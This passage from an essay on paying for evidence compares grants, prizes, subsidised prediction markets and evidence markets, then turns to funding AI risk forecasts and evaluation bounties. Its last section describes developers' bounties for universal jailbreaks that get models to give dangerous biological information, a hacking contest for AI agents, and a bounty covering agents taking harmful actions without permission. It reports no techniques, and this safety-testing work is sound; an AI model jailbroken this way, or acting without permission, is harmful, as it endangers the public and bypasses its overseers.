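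Share prices may reveal little of what investors know. Bond (2025), in *How well do financial prices aggregate dispersed information?*, derived a formula for estimating this from data on prices and dividends. The results suggest that a typical investor's own information is much more informative than the price. Bond also estimates that this information is worth little to the investor. If that is right, research may not pay well even when prices reveal little of what investors know.

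Investors who adopt better tools seem to profit. Galanis cites Sheng and colleagues (2026), who found that hedge funds using generative AI earned abnormal returns 2% to 4% a year higher than other funds. The funds that adopted AI early may already have been better run, so AI may not explain the whole difference. A fund can also earn such returns by reading a public filing a few minutes before its rivals, in which case other investors lose money and the price ends up where it would have without the fund's trades.

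## Grants, prizes, bounties and markets for evidence

Hanson compares three ways a sponsor could pay for the regression on sports and science spending from the first section. With a grant, the researcher writes a proposal, the sponsor asks other experts to review it, and the sponsor pays before anyone knows the result. With a prize, the sponsor promises a fixed sum for the first significant statistical evidence on the subject. With a subsidised market, the sponsor takes bets on future productivity, and the researcher profits by trading on what the regression shows.

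### Paying for an answer instead of an accomplishment

An ordinary prize rewards an accomplishment. For example, a sponsor could have funded the sequencing of the human genome by paying a sum for each base pair to the first group to sequence it. This works if the sponsor can describe the accomplishment, put a value on it and tell who achieved it. Hanson designed the information prize for sponsors who can only name a question, such as how far sea levels would rise with a given amount of greenhouse gas. Many separate findings might help answer it, and most are hard to foresee.

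The sponsor lists the possible answers, including "this question too vague to judge", and decides who will judge them and when. It then gives money to what Hanson calls a dumb broker, which trades by a fixed rule. The 1993 broker is simpler than the logarithmic market maker Hanson designed later. It works like a ladder with a rung at each price. The rung at 60 cents, for instance, holds either contracts or 60 cents for each contract, and anyone may swap a contract for 60 cents or 60 cents for a contract, depending on which the rung holds.

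Suppose the market opens at 50 cents, with about 222 contracts for sale at each one-cent step above that. A trader who has paid $1,000 for a report that says yes buys the roughly 6,667 contracts offered up to 80 cents, at an average price of 65 cents. The contracts are worth 80 cents each on average, so the trader earns back the $1,000.

The sponsor can choose which changes in the forecast to pay for by leaving some rungs empty. A full ladder of this size could cost it about $2,780. If it needs only a good guess, it can fill just the rungs between 20 and 80 cents. The report still earns $1,000, and the sponsor's maximum loss falls to about $2,330.

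An information prize can also pay people who understand only part of the problem. Hanson's example is a market on whether space is curved. A specialist may know how the curvature depends on the Hubble constant, which measures how fast the universe is expanding, without knowing the constant itself. The specialist can offer bets on the curvature that count only if the constant has a certain value. These offers pass some of the subsidy on to whoever can measure the constant. Each specialist will want to keep a profit, though, so very little of the subsidy may reach someone whose measurement is several steps away from the subsidised question.

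Paying someone to settle a bet can cost more than the bet is worth. Hanson suggests using a lottery to cover the fee. Suppose John and Mary have staked $10 in total on whether it will rain, the judge may take at most a tenth of the stakes, and a meteorologist charges $5. The market gambles the $10 on a one-in-five chance of $50. If it wins, the meteorologist takes $5 and the winner of the bet gets $45. If it loses, the contracts become worthless and nobody needs a judge. The traders lose only $1 on average, but they take on far more risk.

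The same method would let a sponsor run markets on thousands of hidden facts and pay to measure only a few. Hanson applies it to satellite images, where someone could visit the spot shown in any one pixel but couldn't visit them all. It partly solves the problem of bets that never settle, as long as a measurement is possible and traders can tolerate the risk.

### Who waits, who risks the money and who picks the questions

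Two of Hanson's critics, Arthur Diamond and Stephen Dukes, worried that researchers would have to wait an unknown time for their reward. Hanson replied that research takes a long and uncertain time however it is funded, so the sponsor can only choose who bears that risk. Researchers on the sponsor's payroll bear almost none and have the weakest incentive to be right. Hanson would rather put the risk on large laboratories, which can raise money from investors and pay their staff ordinary salaries. One of the first court cases about a joint-stock company apparently involved a firm set up to win a prize.

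A laboratory that buys the $1,000 report and trades on it takes a considerable risk, because one time in five it loses $5,756, including the cost of the report. These losses average out over hundreds of projects, but that answer is less convincing for the outsider with an unpopular theory, whom Hanson particularly wanted to help. The outsider would have to persuade investors instead of reviewers, though investors at least lose their own money if they turn down a good idea or back a bad one.

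Diamond also objected that sponsors would need to know which problems scientists can currently solve, and that knowing this is the mark of a good scientist. Hanson replied that sponsors can offer prizes on every important problem they can think of, because an unclaimed prize costs little. That holds if the fact stays hidden, but not if it becomes public anyway while the market is open. The sponsor also has to set money aside. A hundred markets with *b* at $5,190 would tie up about $360,000, even if researchers looked into only three of the questions.

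Hanson admitted that nobody knew whether information prizes would be cost-effective, given the effort of wording questions, judging them and following prices. *Comparing Peer Review And Information Prizes* (Hanson, 1995) proposed a laboratory test of the two methods. Ten people watch a murder mystery with eight suspects. In one version, they publish theories on index cards, earlier authors score each card out of ten, and those whose cards pass share a pot of money. In the other, they trade contracts on each suspect with a ladder broker that gives away the same amount. Other people, playing the sponsor, see only the cards or only the prices, and estimate each suspect's probability of guilt once a minute. Hanson had not yet run the experiment when the proposal appeared.

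Meloso and co-authors compared prizes with markets using the knapsack problem, in which people look for the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited size. The two systems worked equally well. But solving a knapsack problem takes thought but no money, so the result is weak evidence about how either system would work for a laboratory that must first spend $300,000.

The case against grants also rests on little evidence. Hanson argues that reviewers may come to reward fellow insiders and fashionable topics, and that a distant sponsor would struggle to notice. But Boudreau describes causal research on peer review as limited in a chapter revised in January 2026, so we can't say how good the alternatives would have to be to improve on grants.

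### Scott Alexander's tax on bets

The blogger Scott Alexander imagined a market that would pay for experiments directly. Hanson summarised and criticised the plan in the Overcoming Bias post *Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets*. Anyone can list a theory, such as that eating grapes cures cancer, and people bet on whether it is true. For every $10 that losers forfeit, winners receive $9 and $1 goes towards an experiment. Representatives of the two sides choose a neutral scientist, who publishes the design in advance. Bettors who dislike the design can withdraw, and everyone in the field has to predict the result. The experiment then settles the bets.

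At this rate, losers would have to forfeit $10,000 to pay for the $1,000 report. Hanson doubts that enough people would bet on such theories and thinks a sponsor should subsidise those who do instead of taxing them. Bettors could also avoid the tax by moving to another market, unless the law prevented it.

For obscure questions, such as the mass of the Higgs boson, Alexander imagines a science agency adding money to the pot, so that a bettor might lose $10 or gain $11. Hanson objects that anyone who bets can collect the bonus without learning anything. At even odds, a person who bets $10 on each side makes $1 for certain. The bonus adds 80 cents to the expected profit on a $10 bet guided by the $1,000 report and 50 cents to the expected profit on a blind guess, so it increases the incentive to buy the report by only 30 cents for each $10 bet.

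Hanson also expects problems with choosing the scientist, because a rich bettor could buy up contracts just before the vote. And many interesting theories have no direct test.

Alexander's plan at least commits someone to running an experiment and pays the winners afterwards. Hanson would instead subsidise bets on what academics will believe in a century or two, and call them off if no consensus has formed. Traders could sell long before then if others came to share their view, and Hanson has suggested keeping the stakes invested in shares so that they earn a return. A commenter on the post warns that such bets would encourage researchers to hide their data and publish false results. The reply that academics already have many incentives to do both is fair, but betting could still make things worse.

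### Four ways to buy the $1,000 report

| | Grant | Bounty | Scoring-rule contract | Subsidised market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the method? | The researcher, if reviewers approve | The sponsor, when it specifies the evidence | The forecaster | Any trader |
| Who loses money if the research fails? | The sponsor | The researcher | The forecaster | The trader |
| When does payment come? | Before the work | Once the sponsor has checked the evidence | Once the answer is known | Once the answer is known, or earlier if the trader sells |
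| Does the evidence come out? | Usually, in a journal | Yes, if the terms say so | No, only a forecast | No, only a price |
| What if nobody finds anything? | The sponsor has still spent the money | The sponsor pays nothing | The sponsor pays for an uninformed forecast | The sponsor pays nothing, unless the answer gets out while the market is open |

A grant for the report costs $1,000, plus whatever the sponsor spends on reviewing the proposal and checking that the researcher does the work. The researcher will also be thinking about the reviewers who decide on publication. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) points out that most research goes through peer review twice, for funding and then for publication, and that scientists choose their questions with both in mind.

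A bounty that pays for either answer costs the sponsor slightly more than $1,000, plus the cost of checking the report. If the sponsor paid only for a yes, it would have to offer $2,000, because half of the answers are no. It would also receive no report half the time, and couldn't tell whether a laboratory had found a no or never started. A bounty for either answer would also have to be $2,000 if two laboratories were equally likely to deliver first and only the first got paid.

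A scoring-rule contract with its kink at 50% costs $2,667 on average if the forecaster can't put up any money. A subsidised market costs $1,000 on average if it closes before the answer comes out, and about $3,600 if it is still open then.

A sponsor who can describe the report should therefore buy it with a grant or a bounty, which costs no more than a market and delivers the evidence itself. A market is more attractive when the sponsor doesn't know what evidence to ask for. Suppose a $200 phone call to the right person would be as informative as the $1,000 report. A sponsor who offers a bounty for the report never hears about the call, but in a market, someone who thinks of making it keeps the other $800. A sponsor who suspects that such shortcuts exist can start with a small subsidy and raise it slowly.

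If the work often fails, the average cost stays the same but the sums at stake grow. Suppose each $1,000 attempt has a one-in-four chance of producing a usable report. A grant sponsor pays for an average of four attempts per report. A bounty sponsor must promise $4,000, and a market sponsor must raise *b* to about $20,760 and risk losing $14,400.

### A conclusion without its reasons

When a trader with the report pushes the price from 50 cents to 80, everyone else learns roughly the report's conclusion, but not who did the work, how they did it, or what might be wrong with it. Hanson's neutrino laboratory publishes because it wants to sell its contracts before the question settles. A trader who plans to hold contracts until then doesn't have that reason to publish, and might prefer to keep the evidence for the next bet.

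*Collective intelligence in science* shows how much information a probability can leave out. In a simplified version of its example, three explanations for a disease are equally likely. One researcher has ruled out the first and another has ruled out the second, so the third must be right. Each knows only their own result, so each puts the third explanation at 50%. If they see each other's forecasts and assume they have both ruled out the same explanation, they stay at 50%. If they assume they have ruled out different ones, they go to 100%. If they think every degree of overlap is equally likely, they settle on about 69%. An outsider who sees only the final probability can't tell how they reached it, but anyone could deduce the right explanation from the two findings if they were published.

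The market price may be enough for a sponsor who only has to choose between two actions, but a regulator who must defend a decision in court needs the study behind it. Without the reasons for a price, it is also harder to decide what evidence to buy next. If a price of 80 cents rests on one laboratory's report, the sponsor should look for an independent report rather than a copy of the first, but the price doesn't show which report that was.

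### Evidence markets

Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, propose a market that pays people to show their evidence. Traders can submit a forecast, some evidence, or both. The market uses the logarithmic rule, except that *b* falls as good evidence accumulates. A trader who changes the probability of the eventual outcome from *p* to *p*′, and whose evidence lowers *b* from *b*₀ to *b*₁, receives

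payment = *b*₁ ln(*p*′) − *b*₀ ln(*p*)

Suppose the market is at 50%, and the $1,000 report would lower *b* from $5,190 to $4,190. Someone who submits the report without changing the forecast receives $693 whatever the answer is, so people who refuse to gamble can take part. Someone who also moves the forecast to 80% expects $1,500, of which $1,000 is the usual profit and $500 is a bonus for the evidence.

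The expected bonus is the fall in *b* times the uncertainty remaining in the trader's own forecast, *H*(*p*′). Hossain and colleagues see it as an advantage that evidence earns most when the market is most uncertain, but the formula also gives conclusive evidence the smallest bonus. A laboratory that is 99% sure of the answer expects about $3,310 from betting alone. Publishing the proof would add at most $291, if it lowered *b* to zero.

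The bonus comes out of what later traders could have earned. Once *b* has fallen to $4,190, a trader with a second independent report earns $530 from betting instead of $656. This gives traders a reason to reject one another's evidence, so Hossain and colleagues have a language model judge its quality instead. When an outside event will settle the question, the model estimates the probabilities before and after reading each submission, and the size of the change measures the quality. Irrelevant, false or repeated evidence should not change a competent judge's estimates.

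The market can also settle a question using the evidence itself. In Hossain and colleagues' main example, the question is which of several AI models is best at a task, and each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer. After, say, 1,000 test questions, the market scores each model by the share it got right and draws a winner at random, with better odds for higher scores. Each model's chance of winning is proportional to e^(score/τ), where τ, called the temperature, sets how much the scores matter.

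The random draw limits what a trader can gain by hiding awkward test questions. Suppose two models score 80% and 60%, and one trader holds 50 of the 1,000 questions:

| Temperature | Chance that the better model wins | Most that hiding the 50 questions could shift this | Profit from knowing the scores in advance (*b* = $5,190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 25 percentage points | $1,700 |
| 1 | 55% | 2.5 percentage points | $26 |

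At the higher temperature, traders gain little from hiding evidence, or from finding out which model is better in order to bet on it. Hossain and colleagues reply that the sponsor can ignore the draw and count the correct answers. That is reasonable for a sponsor who mainly wants the test questions, but the bonus then has to provide almost all of the traders' reward.

Hossain and colleagues prove that the sponsor can't lose more than it could under the ordinary rule with the opening value of *b*, and that honest forecasts pay best. If an outside event settles the question, traders also do best by submitting all their evidence. If the evidence settles it, traders can gain a little by holding some back, but the sponsor can make that gain as small as it likes by raising the temperature. The proofs don't cover traders who invent evidence. For markets that settle themselves, Hossain and colleagues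 suggest letting people stake money to challenge the language model's rulings, but say that making this safe for real money remains a substantial problem.

They also assume that evidence is free to obtain, since each trader arrives already holding some. Their results therefore concern how to get people to disclose evidence, and they leave the cost of gathering it to future work. The bonus should help cover that cost, because nobody can submit a report they haven't bought. If the $1,000 report lowered *b* by a fifth, an opening *b* of about $3,410 would be enough to cover it, compared with $5,190 in an ordinary market.

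### When nobody will ever see the answer

Some questions have no outcome to observe, such as what would have happened under a different policy. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) use the last forecast in place of the outcome. People forecast in turn, and after each forecast the market has a small chance of ending. If the last person says 80%, a yes contract pays 80 cents and a no contract pays 20. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead.

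The flat fee separates each scored forecaster from the person whose forecast decides their pay. Without that separation, someone who believed 49% might report 99%, knowing that the next person would believe the report and give a similar forecast. If enough independent evidence arrives between the two forecasts, the false report has little effect on the later one. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, if the forecasters' signals are independent given the true outcome.

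*Collective intelligence in science* adds a chat to a similar market. Everyone starts with the same amount of play money. A random draw settles the question, and the chance of a yes equals the final price. The sponsor then pays real rewards in proportion to each person's final holdings of play money. The paper argues that experts would post their evidence in the chat to persuade others to move the price.

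Srinivasan and colleagues also leave costly research to future work. Suppose the market has a 2% chance of ending after each forecast, and the last ten people get the flat fee. Each forecaster then has an 18% chance of receiving the fee whatever they say, so *b* must rise from $5,190 to about $6,350 to pay for the $1,000 report. Even that is enough only if the buyer trusts later forecasters to be honest, because there is another equilibrium in which everyone repeats the same number and the report earns nothing.

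## Funding forecasts of AI risk

Suppose a foundation wants to know whether AI will cause a catastrophe within ten years. The experts it trusts put the chance at 1%, and a laboratory could settle the question with a $1 million study. To fund that study by paying for forecasts, the foundation would have to promise a possible payment of at least $100 million. The winner might wait ten years for the money and then have to argue about whether the event counted as a catastrophe, and in the worst outcomes nobody would survive to collect it.

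### Why a 1% risk needs a $100 million payment

The acquisition incentive, which is how much research raises a forecaster's expected payment, shrinks as the event gets rarer. If payments can differ by at most *B* and the starting probability is *p*, no proper scoring rule can offer an incentive above *pB*. The proof uses the payments a forecaster would receive after a catastrophe, which are *Y* for having forecast "yes", *N* for having forecast "no", and *D* for having skipped the study and forecast *p*.

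1. No study is worth more than one that settles the question, so assume that this one does.
2. With probability *p*, the study finds that the catastrophe is coming. The forecaster switches to "yes" and gains *Y* − *D*, which adds *p*(*Y* − *D*) to the average payment.
3. Otherwise the study rules the catastrophe out, and the forecaster gains something by switching to "no". But they could have forecast "no" without the study, at the risk of losing *D* − *N* after a catastrophe. A proper rule has to make that gamble unattractive, so the gain from this switch can add at most *p*(*D* − *N*) to the average.
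4. The two parts add up to at most *p*(*Y* − *N*), and *Y* − *N* can't exceed *B*.

If *p* is 1% and a study costs $1 million, *B* must be at least $100 million. If the study is right only 80% of the time, that minimum rises to $167 million.

The average cost is much lower. A rule with its kink at 1% would pay $100 million for a correct "yes" and about $1.01 million for a correct "no", or $2 million on average. But the foundation has to be able to pay the $100 million, and the forecaster has to believe that it will.

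Hanson's logarithmic market has the same problem in another form. The foundation would need to set *b* at about $17.9 million. A laboratory that found the catastrophe was coming would then make $82 million, while one that ruled it out would make only $180,000. (The foundation's exposure is below $100 million because traders who wrongly bet against the catastrophe would owe money too.) So 99 times in 100, the laboratory would get the right answer and lose $820,000, and few laboratories could afford to keep taking that loss until they found a catastrophe coming.

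The proof also covers outcomes that nobody survives. If the forecaster can't spend money after a catastrophe, *Y* and *N* are worth the same to them, so the incentive is zero no matter how large *B* is. This holds even for research that would show the risk is negligible, because anyone can forecast "no" without doing the research and be right whenever someone is left to pay them. Paying the forecaster at the start and taking the money back if the world survives may not work either, because the money is worth having only if they can spend it before the deadline, and someone who has spent $100 million may not be able to return it.

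Outcomes less extreme than extinction are hard to judge. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has used a definition of existential catastrophe that includes a collapse keeping the human population below 1 million for at least a million years. The definition is clear, but no judge could confirm such a collapse in time to pay forecasters. Self-resolving markets avoid the wait by paying according to a later forecast instead of the outcome, but then nobody checks the forecasts against what happened.

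### What a ten-year wait does to a market

A long wait can discourage trading even on events that aren't rare. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents, a trader thinks it is worth 60, and the question settles in ten years. The trader expects a gain of 20%, or about 1.8% a year. A safe investment paying 4% a year would turn 50 cents into about 74.

At 4% annual interest, a dollar due in ten years is worth 68 cents today. A trader who thinks an event has a 60% chance of happening would therefore buy "yes" only below 41 cents, and "no" only if "yes" cost more than 73 cents. At any price in between, they do better by not trading. This range is just as wide for a rare event, so the error can be much larger relative to the risk. Someone who knows that the risk of a catastrophe is 1% would pay at most 67 cents for a "no" contract, so the market price could imply a 30% risk for years without giving them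 a financial reason to correct it.

The wait also makes research less profitable. The $1,000 report raises the value of a contract from 50 cents to 80, but 80 cents in ten years is worth 54 cents today. The gain per contract falls from 30 cents to about 4, so the trader has to buy about 24,700 contracts at 50 cents to recover the cost of the report, compared with 3,334 when the question settles at once.

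Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025. Interest of 4% on a contract that stays at 50 cents comes to 2 cents a year, which would cut the 24,700 contracts to about 4,900. However, the exchanges pay interest on a position's current market value, so a trader who buys at 50 cents earns interest on only 25 cents if the price falls to 25, even if their forecast is right.

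No real market has run long enough to show how well this works, so Maresca simulated 400 markets with AI traders. Each market had ten traders with $10,000 apiece. Each trader saw 200 random draws that gave evidence about the event's true probability, which was either 5% or 95%. Each market settled after either four days or two years. Traders could instead put their money into a safe asset, which returned 8% over two years, or a stock-like one, which returned an average of 20% over the same period.

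| Market | Average error of the final price | Share of wealth in the market | Gap between best buying and selling offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 2.0 points | 75% | 1.3 cents |
| Two years, no interest | 2.8 points | 17% | 2.7 cents |
| Two years, with interest | 2.1 points | 62% | 2.3 cents |

Without interest, the long wait added 0.72 percentage points to the error, and paying interest removed about 83% of that. The added error was smaller than expected. A theoretical model that Maresca adapted to this set-up predicted a bias of about 6 points, and an earlier study of the exchange Intrade found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points in markets with more than 100 days to run. Maresca suggests that some of the apparent mispricing on Intrade was ordinary uncertainty about distant events.

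That may be right, but the simulation probably makes long-dated markets look better than they are. Maresca left out cautious traders after a pilot in which they rarely bet. An error of 2 points is also tolerable when the true probability is 5%, but it is twice the size of a 1% risk. The traders were given their evidence, so the experiment shows that interest brings money into a market, but not that it leads anyone to do research. Interest doesn't help with the rare-event limit either.

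### Questions that settle sooner

The usual workaround is to ask about an indicator, something that can be measured soon and bears on the larger risk. For example, a foundation could ask whether any AI model will pass a certain test of dangerous biological knowledge by the end of next year. If the chance is 50%, a $1 million study that settles the question needs a possible payment of only $2 million, and the laboratory gets its money in about a year.

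Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, published a *Request for Proposals* (2026) for AI tools that break vague questions into measurable ones, such as questions about precursors or necessary conditions. It called this especially important for global catastrophic risks, where forecasters rarely find out soon whether they were right.

The market's weakness is that it pays only for what the indicator captures. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1.5% chance if a model passes the test and a 0.5% chance if none does. The test is a fairly good indicator, since the risk is three times as high if a model passes. Yet knowing the result removes only about 2% of the uncertainty (measured as entropy) about whether the catastrophe will happen.

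The indicator also changes what people study. A trader can profit by finding out when a company plans to run the test, even though the timing has little to do with danger. Someone who investigates whether safeguards would stop a capable model from doing harm earns nothing, because the answer doesn't affect whether the model passes the test. A question about the number of reported AI incidents has a similar flaw, since it rewards people who can predict what companies will report as well as people who can predict harm.

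Some evidence suggests that popular indicators don't capture what people disagree about. Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, discusses the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* (2026). Participants forecast both AI's scores on standard tests and its dangers. Progress on the tests was not central to their disagreements about AI's effects, so two people could agree on next year's scores and still disagree about whether AI was likely to kill everyone.

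A sponsor can cover more of the risk by using several indicators, but someone still has to judge how each one relates to the catastrophe. A market can't easily make that judgement, because it would have to pay out on the catastrophe itself, and the *pB* limit would apply again. I think indicators are most useful when someone will act on them directly. If a company has promised to hold back any model that passes the biology test, an early forecast of the result is useful whatever it implies about extinction.

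### What the money buys

As of late 2026, most of the published funding for AI forecasting pays for forecasts, forecasting methods and tools. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has been a major funder. It gave the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) about $6.3 million over three years to test forecasting techniques and build a new platform (Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Research Institute Science of Forecasting*), and another $10.08 million in general support (Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*). It also gave FRI $1.07 million over two years for a panel of experts to forecast AI's capabilities, adoption and economic effects (Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*).

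Coefficient Giving planned to award $8 million to $10 million through the call for proposals, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million, for AI systems that forecast, explain forecasts or help people reason. Less than three weeks after applications closed in February, it said it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund has been inactive since 30 March, but Coefficient Giving still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other programmes, including one on advanced AI.

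The forecasting site Metaculus pays for accuracy. Through *FutureEval*, it offers developers of forecasting bots $175,000 a year in prizes, including $50,000 for each four-month season. Its autumn 2026 Metaculus Cup, open to both newcomers and experienced forecasters, has a prize pool of $5,000.

These prizes are too small to pay for research on any single question. The spring bot tournament had 297 scored questions, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, so its $50,000 in prizes averaged about $168 per question. A competitor would win only a share of that, so the $1,000 report would not be worth buying. Improving a bot is worth the time because the improvement applies to all 297 questions. The prizes therefore reward people for getting better at using evidence that already exists.

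FRI's expert panel is harder to classify. If nobody would otherwise have asked the experts, their answers are new evidence in the same sense as Théo's neighbour poll. But the panel mostly reveals what experts already believe about AI. A flat fee wouldn't give them a financial reason to find out more, though some may do so out of curiosity or professional pride. Rosenberg says forecasts are most useful alongside detailed research reports, ideally by several experts who disagree, and that such research often doesn't exist.

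### Is it worth funding?

Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, argues against donor funding in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026). Abramovitch estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most cost-effective ways to do good, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Donors to other causes can point to lives saved or laws passed, but Abramovitch sees little sign that forecasts have led to better decisions. Abramovitch argues that if forecasts were useful, funders would mostly be hiring forecasting teams or subsidising markets on important questions. Instead, the money has gone to platforms and tools, while commercial exchanges have raised billions on their own.

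Rosenberg replied that forecasting research has informed AI companies' policies on when to hold back more capable models, as well as work at American and British government agencies. Most of the details are confidential. In one public example, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament helped inspire Coefficient Giving's call for better AI tests. Rosenberg also argued that governments and donors will spend billions on AI policy, so it is reasonable to spend a tiny fraction of that to find out whose predictions deserve trust.

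Outsiders can't check the confidential examples, and people who work in forecasting have a reason to think it useful, as Abramovitch pointed out in response. But Rosenberg also volunteers that typical experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) have often underestimated AI's progress on standard tests, and that FRI has yet to identify a group whose AI forecasts people should trust.

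The two also differ on markets. Abramovitch takes the lack of subsidised markets on important questions as a sign that forecasting doesn't work. For catastrophic risks, another possible explanation is the *pB* limit, under which an affordable subsidy would buy hardly any research. Rosenberg similarly says that markets reward long-run and low-probability forecasts poorly, and adds that they discourage people from sharing their reasons. FRI prefers to pay experts directly and to ask conditional questions, such as how much a given safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. That seems sensible, but paying experts for their opinions doesn't reduce the shortage of evidence.

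### When reading is cheap and experiments aren't

Bots have become very good at forecasting from public sources. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with one of the ten best bots on Metaculus. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

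Four of the ten human professionals beat every bot, and a team of all 274 bots finished about 12 points behind the professionals. Many of the extra bots were probably worse forecasters, but adding more readers of the same public sources also doesn't add evidence.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports results from the institute's own test of AI forecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does, even when it shouldn't. *The Copier Line* gives this objection some support. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. A bot can therefore get an excellent score by copying the price, without adding any information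 to the market.

None of these contests tests whether anyone can produce new evidence. Typical Metaculus questions in spring asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. A forecaster could answer both fairly well by reading existing sources. The questions also settled within months, so a good record on them is little evidence that someone can estimate a 1% risk over ten years.

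Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper, and at that price a foundation wouldn't need to subsidise a market to get people to read public documents. But experiments may become harder to fund through markets. Suppose a price is at 50% because nobody has read the public record, which would justify 80%. If AI forecasters read the record and move the price to 80%, a trader who runs an independent experiment that is right 80% of the time can expect to earn about a third less than before, and the sponsor has to raise the subsidy to make up the difference. The opposite can happen when an experiment's result can be interpreted only with the published record, because the result is worth more once AI forecasters have read that record.

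Bots could also help a foundation decide which experiments to fund. Rosenberg notes that an AI won't get bored of making the huge number of conditional forecasts needed to find out which facts divide people. A foundation could ask a bot for the chance of a serious AI incident under each possible result of a proposed test. If the forecast would move from 10% to 30% after one result and to 5% after the other, the test may be worth paying for. If it would stay between 9% and 11% either way, the foundation can skip the test. The bot's forecasts could be wrong, however, and being good at predicting car deliveries is weak evidence that it can predict what a safety test would show.

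## Paying for evidence about AI systems through bounties

A foundation that has picked a safety test worth running can pay for the result directly, without a forecast. An evaluation bounty is a fixed payment for a specified piece of evidence about an AI system, made once somebody has checked the evidence. The evidence might be a new test that others can use, a failure that others can reproduce, or a measurement of what a system can do.

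Bounties suit AI systems well because anyone with access to a model can test it, and a reviewer can often check the result by running the same test on the same version. Payment depends on the evidence, so nobody has to wait ten years or argue about whether a catastrophe happened. A foundation worried about a 1% risk can also buy a $1 million study for about $1 million, instead of promising $100 million to be paid only if the catastrophe happens.

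### New tests and measured abilities

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, used to offer $300 for every hour that a professional would need to complete a new test task. A task that would take a professional ten hours earned its author $3,000, however long the author spent writing it. METR paid more than $100,000, then stopped accepting submissions in November 2024. METR's *Pausing the Bounty* invites people to do contract work on tasks instead.

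The notice doesn't give a reason, but the difficulty of checking tasks may have been part of it. In an early call for tasks, METR wanted to be sure that an agent's failure came from a lack of ability rather than a bug in the task. A reviewer may need many hours to check that for a ten-hour task. Authors also bore all the risk of rejection. When METR asked for hard debugging problems, it offered $60 an hour or $200, whichever was greater, and nothing for submissions that missed its criteria.

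Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) shared this risk in a bounty that ran from late 2024 to March 2025. Applicants first submitted a test design, which technical staff reviewed. Those who passed received £2,000 for computing costs, much like a small grant, and built the test. AISI expected to pay a bounty of £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful test, or £100 to £200 per hour of development.

A sponsor can also pay for a measurement. Evaluators who test a model themselves sometimes greatly underestimate what it can do. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) cites a set of hacking puzzles on which one team got a 40% success rate from a model. Another team got 92% from the same model after five weeks of work.

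Petrov and Volkov's organisation, Palisade Research, therefore put up $7,500 in prizes in March 2025 for AI agents competing against people in a 48-hour hacking contest. It chose puzzles that it expected AI to solve about half the time. Four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20 puzzles, and the best agent placed 20th among 403 registered teams. Models have improved much since then, but the contest is still useful as a test of the method.

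Only two of the fourteen groups Palisade invited took part. The team that placed highest among the AI entrants had not been invited, which shows an advantage of paying anyone who delivers. That team had spent about 500 hours on its agent, far more than a share of $7,500 could pay for, so it probably had other uses for the work. The prize bought a new measurement, but it wasn't a major reason the agent existed.

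Petrov and Volkov see the contest as a sign that a crowd can find abilities that in-house testers miss, but the evidence is mixed. Palisade's own entry, an off-the-shelf coding agent with suitable instructions, also solved 19 puzzles and came one place behind the top AI team. In a second contest that month, the best outside agent solved 20 of 62 puzzles and Palisade's best solved 5, but most of the puzzles were of a kind Palisade hadn't designed its agents for. Either way, the result is a minimum for what the model can do, because a better team might get more out of it.

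### Rewards for failures

Developers mostly use bounties to find failures. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their largest safety rewards for universal jailbreaks, which get a model to break its rules across a wide range of requests. Both companies are mainly interested in requests for dangerous biological information.

In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten of its test questions with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize, cut the questions to five and dropped the $10,000 tier. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The announcement gives no count of earlier applicants or winners.

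Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. The company offered $15,000 in August 2024 and $25,000 in May 2025, according to the forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. Google pays at most $20,000 for an AI flaw and excludes jailbreaks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* compared seven developers in July 2025. It found that Meta restricted its bounties to privacy and security problems, and it listed no bounties for DeepSeek.

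OpenAI also has a broader bounty for safety problems that don't count as security flaws, such as an agent taking harmful actions without permission. It opened to the public on 25 March 2026 (Pinkston, 2026, *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty Program Targeting AI Agent Vulnerabilities*). Within days it had paid two rewards averaging $500, according to DIGIT. By the time of a later check reported in the forum post, it had paid six rewards in total, and the recent average was $250, the minimum payment.

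OpenAI's older security bounty had rewarded 417 bugs by the time the safety bounty opened. The security bounty now pays up to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), but the average payment was far smaller, about $591 in early 2026.

### What a larger reward buys

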